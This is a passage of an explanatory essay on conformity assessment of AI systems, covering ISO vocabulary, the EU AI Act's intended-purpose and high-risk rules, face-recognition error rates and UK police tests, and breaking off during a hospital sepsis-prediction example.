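# Conformity assessment of AI systems in context: intended use, users and organisation

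## What conformity assessment is and why the setting enters into it

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. For example, a laboratory might run current through a kettle to see whether the casing stays safe to touch, or an auditor might read a factory's records to see whether staff follow its procedures. Buyers and regulators depend on this work because they can seldom examine the goods themselves. It also helps exporters, who can avoid a second round of tests if foreign authorities accept their certificate.

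Standards bodies and legislators are now extending conformity assessment to artificial intelligence. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to put them through a conformity assessment before selling them. AI systems are awkward to assess because what they do can depend heavily on the setting, whereas a kettle does much the same thing in every kitchen. What a program for ranking job applications does, for example, depends on the jobs, the applicants, who reads the ranking and how that person treats the applications in the bottom half. Whether an assessor can pronounce on the program without knowing any of this depends on what exactly the assessor is asserting, so the terms need to be defined first.

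### Objects, requirements and schemes

The terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), in 2025. The standard defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

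The *object of conformity assessment* is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, but ISO's list also includes processes, installations, data, designs, claims, persons, organisations and any combination of these. A *specified requirement* is a need or expectation that has been stated, for instance in a regulation or a technical standard. It can be detailed, such as a maximum temperature for the kettle's casing, or general, such as that the kettle be safe. A *scheme* is the set of rules that describes the objects, identifies the requirements and sets the assessment method. Every scheme has an owner responsible for maintaining it, which may be a public authority, a trade association or the certification body itself.

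ISO deliberately does not define "conformity" on its own. An object conforms to particular requirements, and an assessment is no more useful than the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrate this with a coffee pot. If a standard for electrical safety covers the cord but not the heating element, a pot could pass every test in the standard and still be dangerous.

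An assessment follows a fixed series of steps. Suppose a certification body takes on the program for ranking job applications. In *selection*, it chooses which version of the program to examine, which documents to ask for and which sample of applications to run. In *determination*, it gathers evidence by testing the program or examining its records. In *review*, someone considers whether the selection and the evidence were suitable and sufficient. The body then decides whether they show that the program meets the requirements. If they do, it issues a statement of conformity with a defined scope, a step called *attestation*. In *surveillance*, the body repeats some of the earlier activities at intervals for as long as the statement is to remain valid, and it can suspend or withdraw the statement if the program no longer meets the requirements.

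Most of the problems discussed below start in the first step, although they are usually noticed much later. Nobody can run every possible job application through the program, so the body takes a sample. To judge whether the sample was suitable, a reviewer has to ask what purpose it was meant to serve.

### Who assesses, and by which activity

Testing, inspection and audit are different ways of gathering evidence. In *testing*, the assessor follows a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of the object, and the result is often a number. In *inspection*, the inspector examines the object and decides whether it conforms, checking off detailed requirements and using professional judgement for general ones. In an *audit*, the auditor collects information about the object and evaluates how far it meets requirements fixed in advance. Audits usually cover processes and management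 systems (an organisation's documented policies, roles and routines).

*Certification* is a later step, in which a third party issues an attestation. Carnahan and Phelps note that testing includes no attestation, though it can serve as the basis for one. This matters for AI because developers publish many benchmark scores, which in this vocabulary are test results. Somebody still has to compare a score with a requirement, decide whether the test was the right one and attest to the conclusion.

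The parties differ in their relation to the object being assessed. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object, even if that organisation hires and controls an outside consultant to do the work. A second party, such as a buyer, a consumer group or a government procurement office, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

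The independence that gives a certificate its weight also places the certifier at some distance from the place of use. The second party normally knows the setting best. A hospital that tries out a system on its own wards before relying on it, for example, has carried out a second-party conformity assessment. ISO calls a first-party attestation a *declaration* and a third-party attestation a *certification*, but notes that no corresponding term exists for a second-party attestation such as the hospital's.

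In *accreditation*, an authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS, hold in *AI Certification* that only an accredited third party may certify. ISO's looser definition requires a third party but not accreditation. But Kuch and Kirmes have a good reason to care about accreditation. World trade rules depend on countries recognising each other's assessments, and a country will recognise a foreign certificate only if the methods behind it are objective, reproducible and comparable. This is the most important argument for uniform tests, and anyone who argues for taking the setting into account has to answer it.

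### What there is to assess in an AI system

"Assessing the AI" can mean several quite different things. Kuch and Kirmes sort them by the object being assessed and match each object with suitable activities and the international standard that governs the assessor's work.

| Object | Suitable activity | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that provides or uses the AI | Audit of its management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
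| Dataset | Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| | Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| AI model | Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| | Validation | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| | Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Software through which users interact | Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| | Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Hardware | Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| | Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Whole AI system with all its components | Certification, including surveillance and monitoring | ISO/IEC 17065 |

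A result for one row does not apply to another. For example, a well-documented dataset can be used to train a poor model, and a company with exemplary routines can release a bad product.

The table also makes assessment look more feasible than it currently is. Kuch and Kirmes think the general procedures are in place and need no additions for AI, but that agreed metrics and thresholds are missing. An assessor testing a dataset for bias needs an agreed quantity to measure and a threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and the same applies to testing a model's robustness. Without these, two laboratories can examine the same dataset and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that for complex models such as deep neural networks, assessors have to proceed indirectly, through the provider's management system and through monitoring in operation.

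Something similar happened earlier with ordinary software. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes how assessors of medical devices came to insist on examining a software maker's entire quality system, because nobody can test software exhaustively and product checks alone gave too little assurance. The current rules for medical devices no longer require that route, but according to the report, no maker of software devices is known to have chosen another.

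The table has no row for the system at its place of use, with the people and routines around it. The last row goes no further than the system's own components, and the first covers an organisation's management of AI in general. The vocabulary allows such a row, since ISO's list of possible objects includes an "installation" and any combination of the others. The rules for schemes are moving in the same direction. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of the standard on schemes, widens its subject from product certification to all kinds of conformity assessment and includes an annex on schemes that combine several types of object. ISO lists the revised standard for publication in March 2027.

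### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, which checks whether something was built to its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it is fit for what people will use it for. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) applies this distinction to AI, where verification looks at the product and validation looks at the fit between the product and its intended purpose.

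ISO distinguishes verification from validation slightly differently. It defines verification as a confirmation of truthfulness and validation as a confirmation of plausibility "for a specific intended use or application". Verification suits claims about existing results, while validation suits claims about future use. The weaker word "plausibility" seems appropriate because nobody can yet observe that use.

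Suppose the ranking program's specification requires it to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 90 percent of a reference set of 10,000 applications. An assessor with the program and the reference set can verify this in an afternoon, wherever she works and whoever will buy the program. Now suppose a hospital wants to use the program to shortlist nurses, and its recruiter reads only the top twenty names. To judge whether the program is fit for that use, the assessor has to find out about the hospital, because the 90 percent figure isn't enough. The reference set may contain few nurses, and the figure counts a disagreement about a hopeless candidate the same as a disagreement about the best one.

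Validation therefore always needs a setting, while verification needs one only to the extent that the specification mentions it. If the specification had required 90 percent agreement on nursing applications to that hospital, the assessor would have had to go there. Most engineering standards handle context this way, by writing it into the requirements, which is why much depends on who writes them and what they know at the time.

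In machine learning, "validation" commonly means tuning a model by checking it on data held back from training. That is part of development, and a model can pass it without anyone having asked what the model is for. Kuch and Kirmes likewise separate the developer's own testing and validation from conformity assessment, whose methods require international agreement and must work across many different systems.

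### The argument for including the setting

With the terms in hand, the argument that an assessor must know the setting goes as follows.

1. The requirements that people most want an AI system to meet use words such as *safe*, *accurate enough* and *fair*.
2. These words describe a system in a use.
3. Evidence that an assessor gathers without regard to the use therefore supports at most a conditional claim: the system is safe, accurate enough or fair *if* the use resembles the conditions of the test.
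4. People who rely on an assessment want to know about a particular use, and for that somebody has to show that the condition holds.
5. So an assessment must bring the setting into its evidence, or state the conditions on which its result depends, or claim less.

The second step matters most. Whether a system is accurate enough depends on its use as well as on the system itself. Bisconti and Galisai observe that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in moderating online content would be intolerable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, where a miss has more serious consequences. Safety and fairness also depend on use. In their safety example, a program that estimates the probability of equipment failure can do little harm by itself. The danger comes from how operators read the estimate, how maintenance schedules adapt to it and how a run of false alarms affects the operators' trust.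 For fairness, suppose the ranking program places older applicants too low. If the employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, those applicants lose a chance at the job. If the employer uses it to offer the lowest-ranked applicants extra help with the application form, the same error makes older applicants more likely to get help.

Some requirements can be assessed uniformly because they do not depend on how a system is used. For example, an assessor anywhere can check that the ranking program records the date and software version of every ranking. Uniform assessment covers less than it may seem, though, because whether the log is good enough still depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai note that a logging policy which suits a shop's chatbot would fail the needs of a forensic audit in law enforcement.

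A better objection is that a laboratory could certify AI systems as it does water pipes, without examining where they will be used. Carnahan and Phelps describe a performance standard for water pipes that sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a test for whether a sample withstands it. The laboratory certifies only that the pipe holds up to that pressure, and never visits a building. The plumber checks the pressure on site, and this arrangement works well.

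The pipe standard works because one measurable quantity, water pressure, captures most of what matters about the setting. The laboratory can state its condition as a pressure, and the plumber can check it with a gauge. If AI systems had a comparable quantity, the third step of the argument would cause no difficulty, because conditional claims would be easy to state and their conditions easy to check. AI systems currently have no agreed measure of this kind, which is the lack that Kuch and Kirmes identify. Bisconti and Galisai add that small changes in the data a model receives can cause large drops in its performance, so "resembles the test conditions" is hard to define and harder to check. These are limits of current measurement, and research may change them, sooner for some kinds of system than for others.

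Assessment without context is still useful, because it can support a conditional claim. If a laboratory has shown once that a model performs well on data of a certain kind, a hundred buyers need only check whether their data are of that kind, which takes less work than a hundred full assessments. Without shared methods, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would face different evidence each time. But the argument does rule out certifying a result that holds under test conditions as though it held everywhere.

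### Where the argument comes from

Designers of computer interfaces had already met this problem by the 1990s, when people wanted to know whether a product was "usable". ISO's usability standard, ISO 9241-11, dates from 1998 and defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified *context of use*, which includes the users, their tasks, their equipment and their physical and social surroundings. Under this definition, nobody can say whether a product is usable until the users, goals and context are specified. But this follows from how the committee chose to define usability, so it doesn't show that safety depends on context in the same way.

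In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of components and belongs to the whole system. Studying a single valve cannot show whether a chemical plant is safe, and she considers it meaningless to call the valve safe without knowing its place in the plant. She distinguishes safety from reliability, which a component can have by itself. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999, illustrates the difference. On the most probable account, the landing legs sent a brief false signal as they unfolded, the software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software had each behaved as their designers expected. Testing either one alone would have missed the fault,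 which lay in how they worked together.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, applies the same idea to fairness. A sociotechnical system is software together with the people, routines, rules and equipment around it. Computer scientists work by abstraction, drawing a boundary around a problem and ignoring what lies outside. The paper describes five "traps" that result from this habit, two of which bear directly on assessment. The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is meant to hold. For example, developers may balance the errors of a risk score for defendants but forget the judge, who may follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. The *portability trap* is moving a tool from one social setting to another and assuming that it will keep its merits.

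Of these sources, Leveson's case supports the second step of the argument most strongly, because it rests on accidents that investigators have traced in detail. Selbst and colleagues offer a conceptual diagnosis, and evidence from actual deployments is needed to show how often the traps do harm.

### The legal position in Europe

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are defined largely by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists systems that score exams, sort CVs or score credit applicants, along with safety components in products such as surgical robots.

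The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of a listed use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For machinery, the legislators left the requirements to the sector's own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent ones to it by 2 August 2028.

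Systems already on the market have a grace period. If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same model without new certification until the design changes significantly. Moving the system to a different kind of site without changing its design does not count as such a change.

The legislators gave late standards as a main reason for the delay. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad, and *harmonised standards* supply the technical detail. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write them, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. If only part of a standard is cited, the Commission's standardisation request for the Act limits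 the presumption to the requirements which that part covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the legal effect comes from the citation, and that it shifts the burden of proof without removing the duty to comply. The Commission has put it more strongly, describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

Progress on the standards has been slow. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology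 regulation. The Parliament's timeline lists all the others as still in development in October 2026. The unfinished work includes CEN-CENELEC's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, a project dating from October 2024 that is to map the assessment activities onto the phases of an AI system's life.

A provider can therefore now gain the presumption of conformity for how it organises its work. No cited standard yet covers the accuracy of its system or the quality of its data, so it must demonstrate conformity on those points itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the one cited standard is not specific to any sector.

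## How the intended purpose determines the requirements, the tests and the procedure

An assessment under the AI Act takes account of the setting mainly through the system's *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the setting and conditions in which customers are to use it, as stated in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The definition and the other provisions discussed here are taken from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act that incorporates the July 2026 changes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the concept to product safety law.

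Whether a system needs a conformity assessment depends on its intended purpose, as do the data, the error measures and the choice of assessor. The Act defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a performance figure for one purpose does not apply to another.

A face recognition program might compare two photographs of faces, score their similarity from 0 to 1, and report a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. An airport can install it at a passport gate to compare each traveller with the photo in the passport they present. A police force can connect the same code to street cameras to compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people.

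### Which uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. One entry covers *remote biometric identification systems*, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. The crowd scanner fits this description. The entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which is all the passport gate does. Another covers systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, but excludes the verification of travel documents. The gate probably falls outside both entries, though a lawyer could dispute whether matching a face to a passport only verifies the document.

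Live scanning by the police also comes under Article 5, which prohibits certain practices. Police may use real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places only where this is strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. A change of purpose alone can therefore turn a program that needs no conformity assessment into one that is illegal unless an exception applies.

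A system can also become high-risk through the product that contains it. Under Article 6(1), this happens if the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Suppose a manufacturer builds the face-matching program into a radiotherapy machine to block treatment if the wrong patient is on the table. The program does the same one-to-one check as at the passport gate, but its purpose is now to prevent harm to health, which makes it a safety component. EU law also requires third-party assessment of radiotherapy machines, so the program is high-risk. If it only saved staff from typing the patient's name, it would normally not be a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health.

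Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must be intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether the exception applies, documents its reasons, registers the system, and shows the authorities its reasons if they ask.

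The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, because such involvement changes neither the purpose nor the area of use. The Commission therefore seems unlikely to accept a provider's argument that its crowd scanner merely prepares an officer's decision. The draft appeared in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines, and the guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission's reading.

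### Risks, data and accuracy

The intended purpose of a high-risk system also determines what its provider must do to meet the requirements. Article 9 requires the provider to analyse the risks of using the system as intended and of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. Article 3(13) defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, an officer using the crowd scanner might treat an alert as proof of identity, or add photos to the watchlist that are too blurred to match reliably. The provider must address only the risks it can reduce through design or through information to the deployer. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the purpose.

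The rule on foreseeable misuse has a gap because it applies only to high-risk systems. Airport staff could foreseeably use the cameras at the passport gate to search the queue for wanted people. Article 9 does not oblige the gate's provider to consider this, because the gate is not high-risk. The foreseeable misuse does not by itself make the gate high-risk either, because Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose.

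The legislators took a different approach in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the ban covers systems made for this purpose and, whatever purpose the provider has stated, systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A similar rule for high-risk uses would cover gate software that can easily scan a crowd, but it would also burden many providers whose customers never use the software that way.

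Under Article 10, the training and test data for a high-risk system must be representative of the people on whom deployers will use it. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. For example, travellers at a passport gate stand still and face the camera in even light, while people in a street look down at their phones, wear hoods and walk behind one another. Test images from the gate would therefore be poor evidence of how a system would perform in the street.

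Article 42 adds a presumption that does not depend on a standard. If the provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the setting of its intended use, authorities presume that the system meets the Act's requirement on settings. To qualify, a provider needs data from far more places if it names "public spaces in Europe" as the setting than if it names the railway stations of one city. None of this applies to the passport gate, so an airport that wants representative testing has to require it in the contract.

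Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, and explain in the technical documentation why the metric suits the system. An assessor must therefore judge the choice of metric as well as the result, and for face matching that choice makes a large difference.

### One error rate in two uses

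Suppose that in laboratory tests the program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. This is its *false match rate*. Now suppose that 50,000 people walk past the police cameras in a day and the watchlist has 10,000 entries. The program compares every face with every entry:

50,000 faces × 10,000 entries = 500 million comparisons

500 million comparisons × 1 false match per million = about 500 false alerts

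About one innocent passer-by in a hundred sets off an alert. At the passport gate, each traveller needs only one comparison, and a false match can occur only if the traveller is carrying someone else's passport. Even if all 50,000 travellers a day were impostors, the program would let through an average of one every twenty days.

A provider could truthfully advertise both products as 99.9999 percent accurate per comparison. For the crowd scanner, a better measure is the *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that still return a match. Here it is about 1 percent, ten thousand times the false match rate. It grows with the size of the watchlist, so an assessor cannot calculate it without knowing how many people the police want to find.

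The calculation uses the laboratory average, which may not hold for the faces being compared. If the watchlist consists mostly of young men and the crowd is leaving a football match, more pairs of faces will resemble each other than in a mixed sample, and false alerts will be more common.

The same error also has different consequences in the two uses. At the gate, a false match lets an impostor into the country, while a missed match sends an honest traveller to a staffed desk. In the street, a false match can lead officers to stop an innocent person, while a missed match lets a wanted person walk on. To cut false alerts from 500 a day to five, the police would need a false match rate of one in 100 million. They could get closer to that rate by raising the threshold, but the program would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

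Human checks reduce the harm from false alerts but take staff time. Article 14 forbids deployers of remote identification systems from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. In the example, the false alerts alone would require up to 1,000 human checks a day. National or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities from the two-person rule where legislators consider it disproportionate.

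### What British police tests found about the threshold

Tests of police systems in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, show how much depends on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the national measurement institute, tested face matching for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the two forces already knew from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that their algorithm performed well. They wanted to know how it performed in operation. The laboratory planned the evaluation to conform to an international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, and examined three uses: live scanning, searches with stored images, and checks that an officer starts on the spot. A standard method can therefore be used to assess particular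 uses.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system used NEC's NeoFace V4 software, Computer Weekly reported. With the threshold at 0.6 or higher, the system produced very few false matches and no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. Differences between groups appeared at lower thresholds. Tony Mansfield presented the results to members of Parliament and told them that at low settings the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined". He added that he did not believe the police used those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

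The result at 0.6 is encouraging, but weaker than it seems. False matches are rare at a high threshold, so even a large test yields few to compare between groups and could miss a real difference. The test does show that any statement about the fairness of this software needs to specify the threshold.

The settings went wrong for the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. Police forces search it with an image of a suspect, for example from a security camera. The laboratory found that the error rates of the Cognitec algorithm differed significantly by ethnicity, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. DIGIT reports that the false positive identification rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects,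 although the laboratory tied the problem to a limited set of circumstances. In those circumstances, a search for someone not in the database was more than a hundred times as likely to return a wrong candidate if the person was Black than if the person was white.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained of getting fewer potential suspects from a more accurate version of the technology, and successfully lobbied to use the one known to be biased. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, replied that trained staff check the results by hand, and that it had bought a new algorithm which the police can run at settings without significant demographic variation. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office but learned of the bias only the week before it issued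 its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

An investigator who uses face matching to find leads may well want a long list of candidates, but any harm from a wrong match falls on someone else. If a certificate names the software but not the match threshold, the user alone decides how long that list is. Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the circumstances that could affect its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. For face matching, this information is of little use unless the threshold is stated too.

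### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the assessment procedure depends on the system's intended purpose. Under *internal control*, the provider does the whole assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The alternative involves a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved for work under EU law. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can require more tests or run its own, and it carries out surveillance after the assessment.

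For the face-matching program, the rules work out as follows.

| Use | Legal class | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Passport gate compares a traveller with the passport photo | Probably not high-risk | None required |
| Radiotherapy machine checks that it has the right patient | High-risk, as a safety component | Notified body, under the procedure for medical devices |
| Stadium compares the crowd with a list of banned fans | High-risk, where other law permits the use | Provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
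| Police search stored footage for a suspect | High-risk, where other law permits the use | As for the stadium, but a public authority takes the notified body's place |
| Police scan a live crowd in a public place | Prohibited outside the three exceptions, high-risk within them | As for stored footage |

Biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which a provider may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. In the other seven areas, which include education, employment, credit and law enforcement, providers use internal control whether or not harmonised standards exist. For example, the provider of the program for ranking job applications assesses it alone. The Commission can extend the role of notified bodies to these areas after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

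A provider of a biometric system can assess its product alone if cited standards cover all the requirements and it applies them in full. No cited standard yet covers accuracy or data, so a provider of crowd scanners that had to comply today would need a notified body. Self-assessment is reasonable if the standards leave little to judgement. But if they require the provider to choose a metric and a threshold "appropriate to the intended purpose", the provider will be assessing its own most important decision.

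### Who writes the purpose, and how

The provider writes the intended purpose because it knows what it designed the system to do. A written purpose also gives an assessor something fixed to assess before the system has any customers. One assessment can then serve every customer who uses the system as described.

But the provider also has an interest in the outcome, and can write the purpose to suit itself. A narrow purpose, such as describing the face-matching program as a tool for one-to-one verification only, keeps the program out of the high-risk class, saves the cost of collecting data from streets and stations, and leaves the customer responsible for other uses. A vague purpose, such as "identity solutions for public and private organisations", attracts more buyers and gives an assessor little to test against.

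Defining the intended purpose narrowly can be legitimate. A manufacturer who certifies a pipe only up to a stated pressure also limits the claim, and this helps plumbers. A narrow purpose misleads only if the provider expects customers to ignore it or encourages them to. The Act addresses this by counting sales and promotional material as part of the purpose. If a brochure shows the verification tool picking faces out of a crowd, the provider will have trouble claiming that it never intended this use.

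The Commission's draft guidelines take the same approach. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that classification depends on how the provider presents a system on the market as well as on its technical features. The draft specifically addresses documents that present a system as suitable for all kinds of contexts without defining the permitted uses. Gowling WLG, another law firm, adds that the stated purpose must be consistent across all materials, and that a provider must describe each use if there are several. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, interprets the draft to mean that a disclaimer in the terms of service is disregarded if the marketing invites the excluded use.

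These rules work better when a provider's materials contradict each other, because an authority can compare, for example, a brochure with a disclaimer. The authority has much less evidence if the provider's documents consistently describe verification, the marketing is discreet and customers discover the other use themselves.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

Suppose the airport connects its gate software to a watchlist and to the cameras in the departure hall, giving it a new purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. The airport would then have to manage the risks, obtain suitable data, write the documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. Changing the purpose of a system that was already high-risk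 can have the same effect, because the change can count as a substantial modification.

An organisation can easily become a provider by accident. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft has forbidden this use. The employer might then have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, and one lawyer quoted there calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb". The wording is open to dispute, because the Act defines the purpose by what the provider has written, and the employee has not changed that text. Article 25 makes most sense if putting a system to a new use counts as changing its purpose, but the rules do not yet apply, so no court has decided the question.

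The airport knows its own departure hall but not how the program works inside, so it will need help from the original provider. In July 2026 the legislators spelled out that the original provider must provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. They kept an exemption from all these duties for providers that have clearly specified that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one. The exemption is sensible when a customer ignores the provider's instructions, but it also gives providers another reason to write the purpose narrowly. As a result, the airport may have to assess a program about which it can find out very little.

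### Procedures borrowed from product law

For safety components such as the patient check, the Act relies on procedures from the product's own legislation. Jacobs, Kuch, Kirmes and a colleague (2026), all at the German accreditation body DAkkS, criticise this design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They mapped every procedure that these laws allow for each product category.

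Jacobs and colleagues first criticise how AI safety components are classified. A component is high-risk only if the product law requires a third party to assess the product, and legislators mostly wrote these laws without AI in mind. They considered how dangerous a product was, but not how much more dangerous AI might make it. The link between third-party assessment and high-risk status therefore fails where AI adds the danger, or where a product law waives third-party assessment for unrelated reasons. Jacobs and colleagues accept that the link looks sensible at first sight, since a machine that can injure people deserves more scrutiny than one that cannot.

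The clearest example from Jacobs and colleagues is custom-made medical devices. EU medical device rules put software in the highest risk class if it informs medical decisions that could cause death. Yet if such software is custom-made and not implanted in the body, it needs no third-party assessment. An AI safety component in it is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this.

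They also object to the procedures. In one common combination of procedures, a notified body examines a specimen of the product and the manufacturer then checks its own production. This suits a product that stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI system may keep learning, or behave in ways that an assessor cannot predict from a single examination, so the assessor also needs to examine how the provider handles such changes and to return later. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the proposed Digital Omnibus would add an audit of the quality management system but drop the mandatory check of the AI system's documentation.

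The final law largely meets this objection. The amended Article 43 requires an assessment of the quality management system, followed by surveillance, and keeps the check of the documentation. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid a third party by applying harmonised standards, the same article still allows this if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is unclear how this option fits with the audit and surveillance rules, which are written for cases where a notified body does the work.

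The main argument for borrowing is that it spares manufacturers a second assessment of the same product. The Commission had this aim as early as 2020, and the European Union repeats it in the Omnibus. It argues that the Act adds requirements for risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and lets manufacturers build these requirements into procedures they already follow. It also defends a narrow definition of safety components, arguing that the old one risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. Another advantage of borrowing is that assessors are more likely to understand the setting. A body that has assessed radiotherapy machines for years knows how hospitals use them, while a general AI laboratory may not.

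These are good reasons for having one assessor follow one procedure, but they do not explain why a product law that predates the AI component should determine whether the Act's requirements apply to that component. The legislators could have closed the gap for custom-made devices without requiring any second assessment, but they kept that condition for classification in the July 2026 amendments.

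## Why the same system performs differently from one site to another

Assessors decide what to measure from a system's intended purpose, but two organisations can use the same system for the same purpose and get very different accuracy. This has happened in American hospitals with a program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The program, supplied by the patient-records software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

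In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis prediction program on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Accuracy varied so much between sites that they advise every hospital to test the program on its own patients.

### How often an alarm is right

One of the four was the University of Michigan, where 4.1 percent of the visits counted in the test involved sepsis. This share is the *prevalence*. At that rate, 410 of every 10,000 visits involve sepsis and 9,590 do not.

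The program correctly flagged 246 of the patients who developed sepsis, or 60 percent, before it set in. This percentage is its *sensitivity*. It raised no alarm for 83 percent of the patients without sepsis, which is its *specificity*. The other 17 percent, about 1,630 patients, got false alarms.

When a nurse sees an alarm, the chance that it is right is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. Here, 246 of 1,876 alarms are correct, so the PPV is 13 percent.

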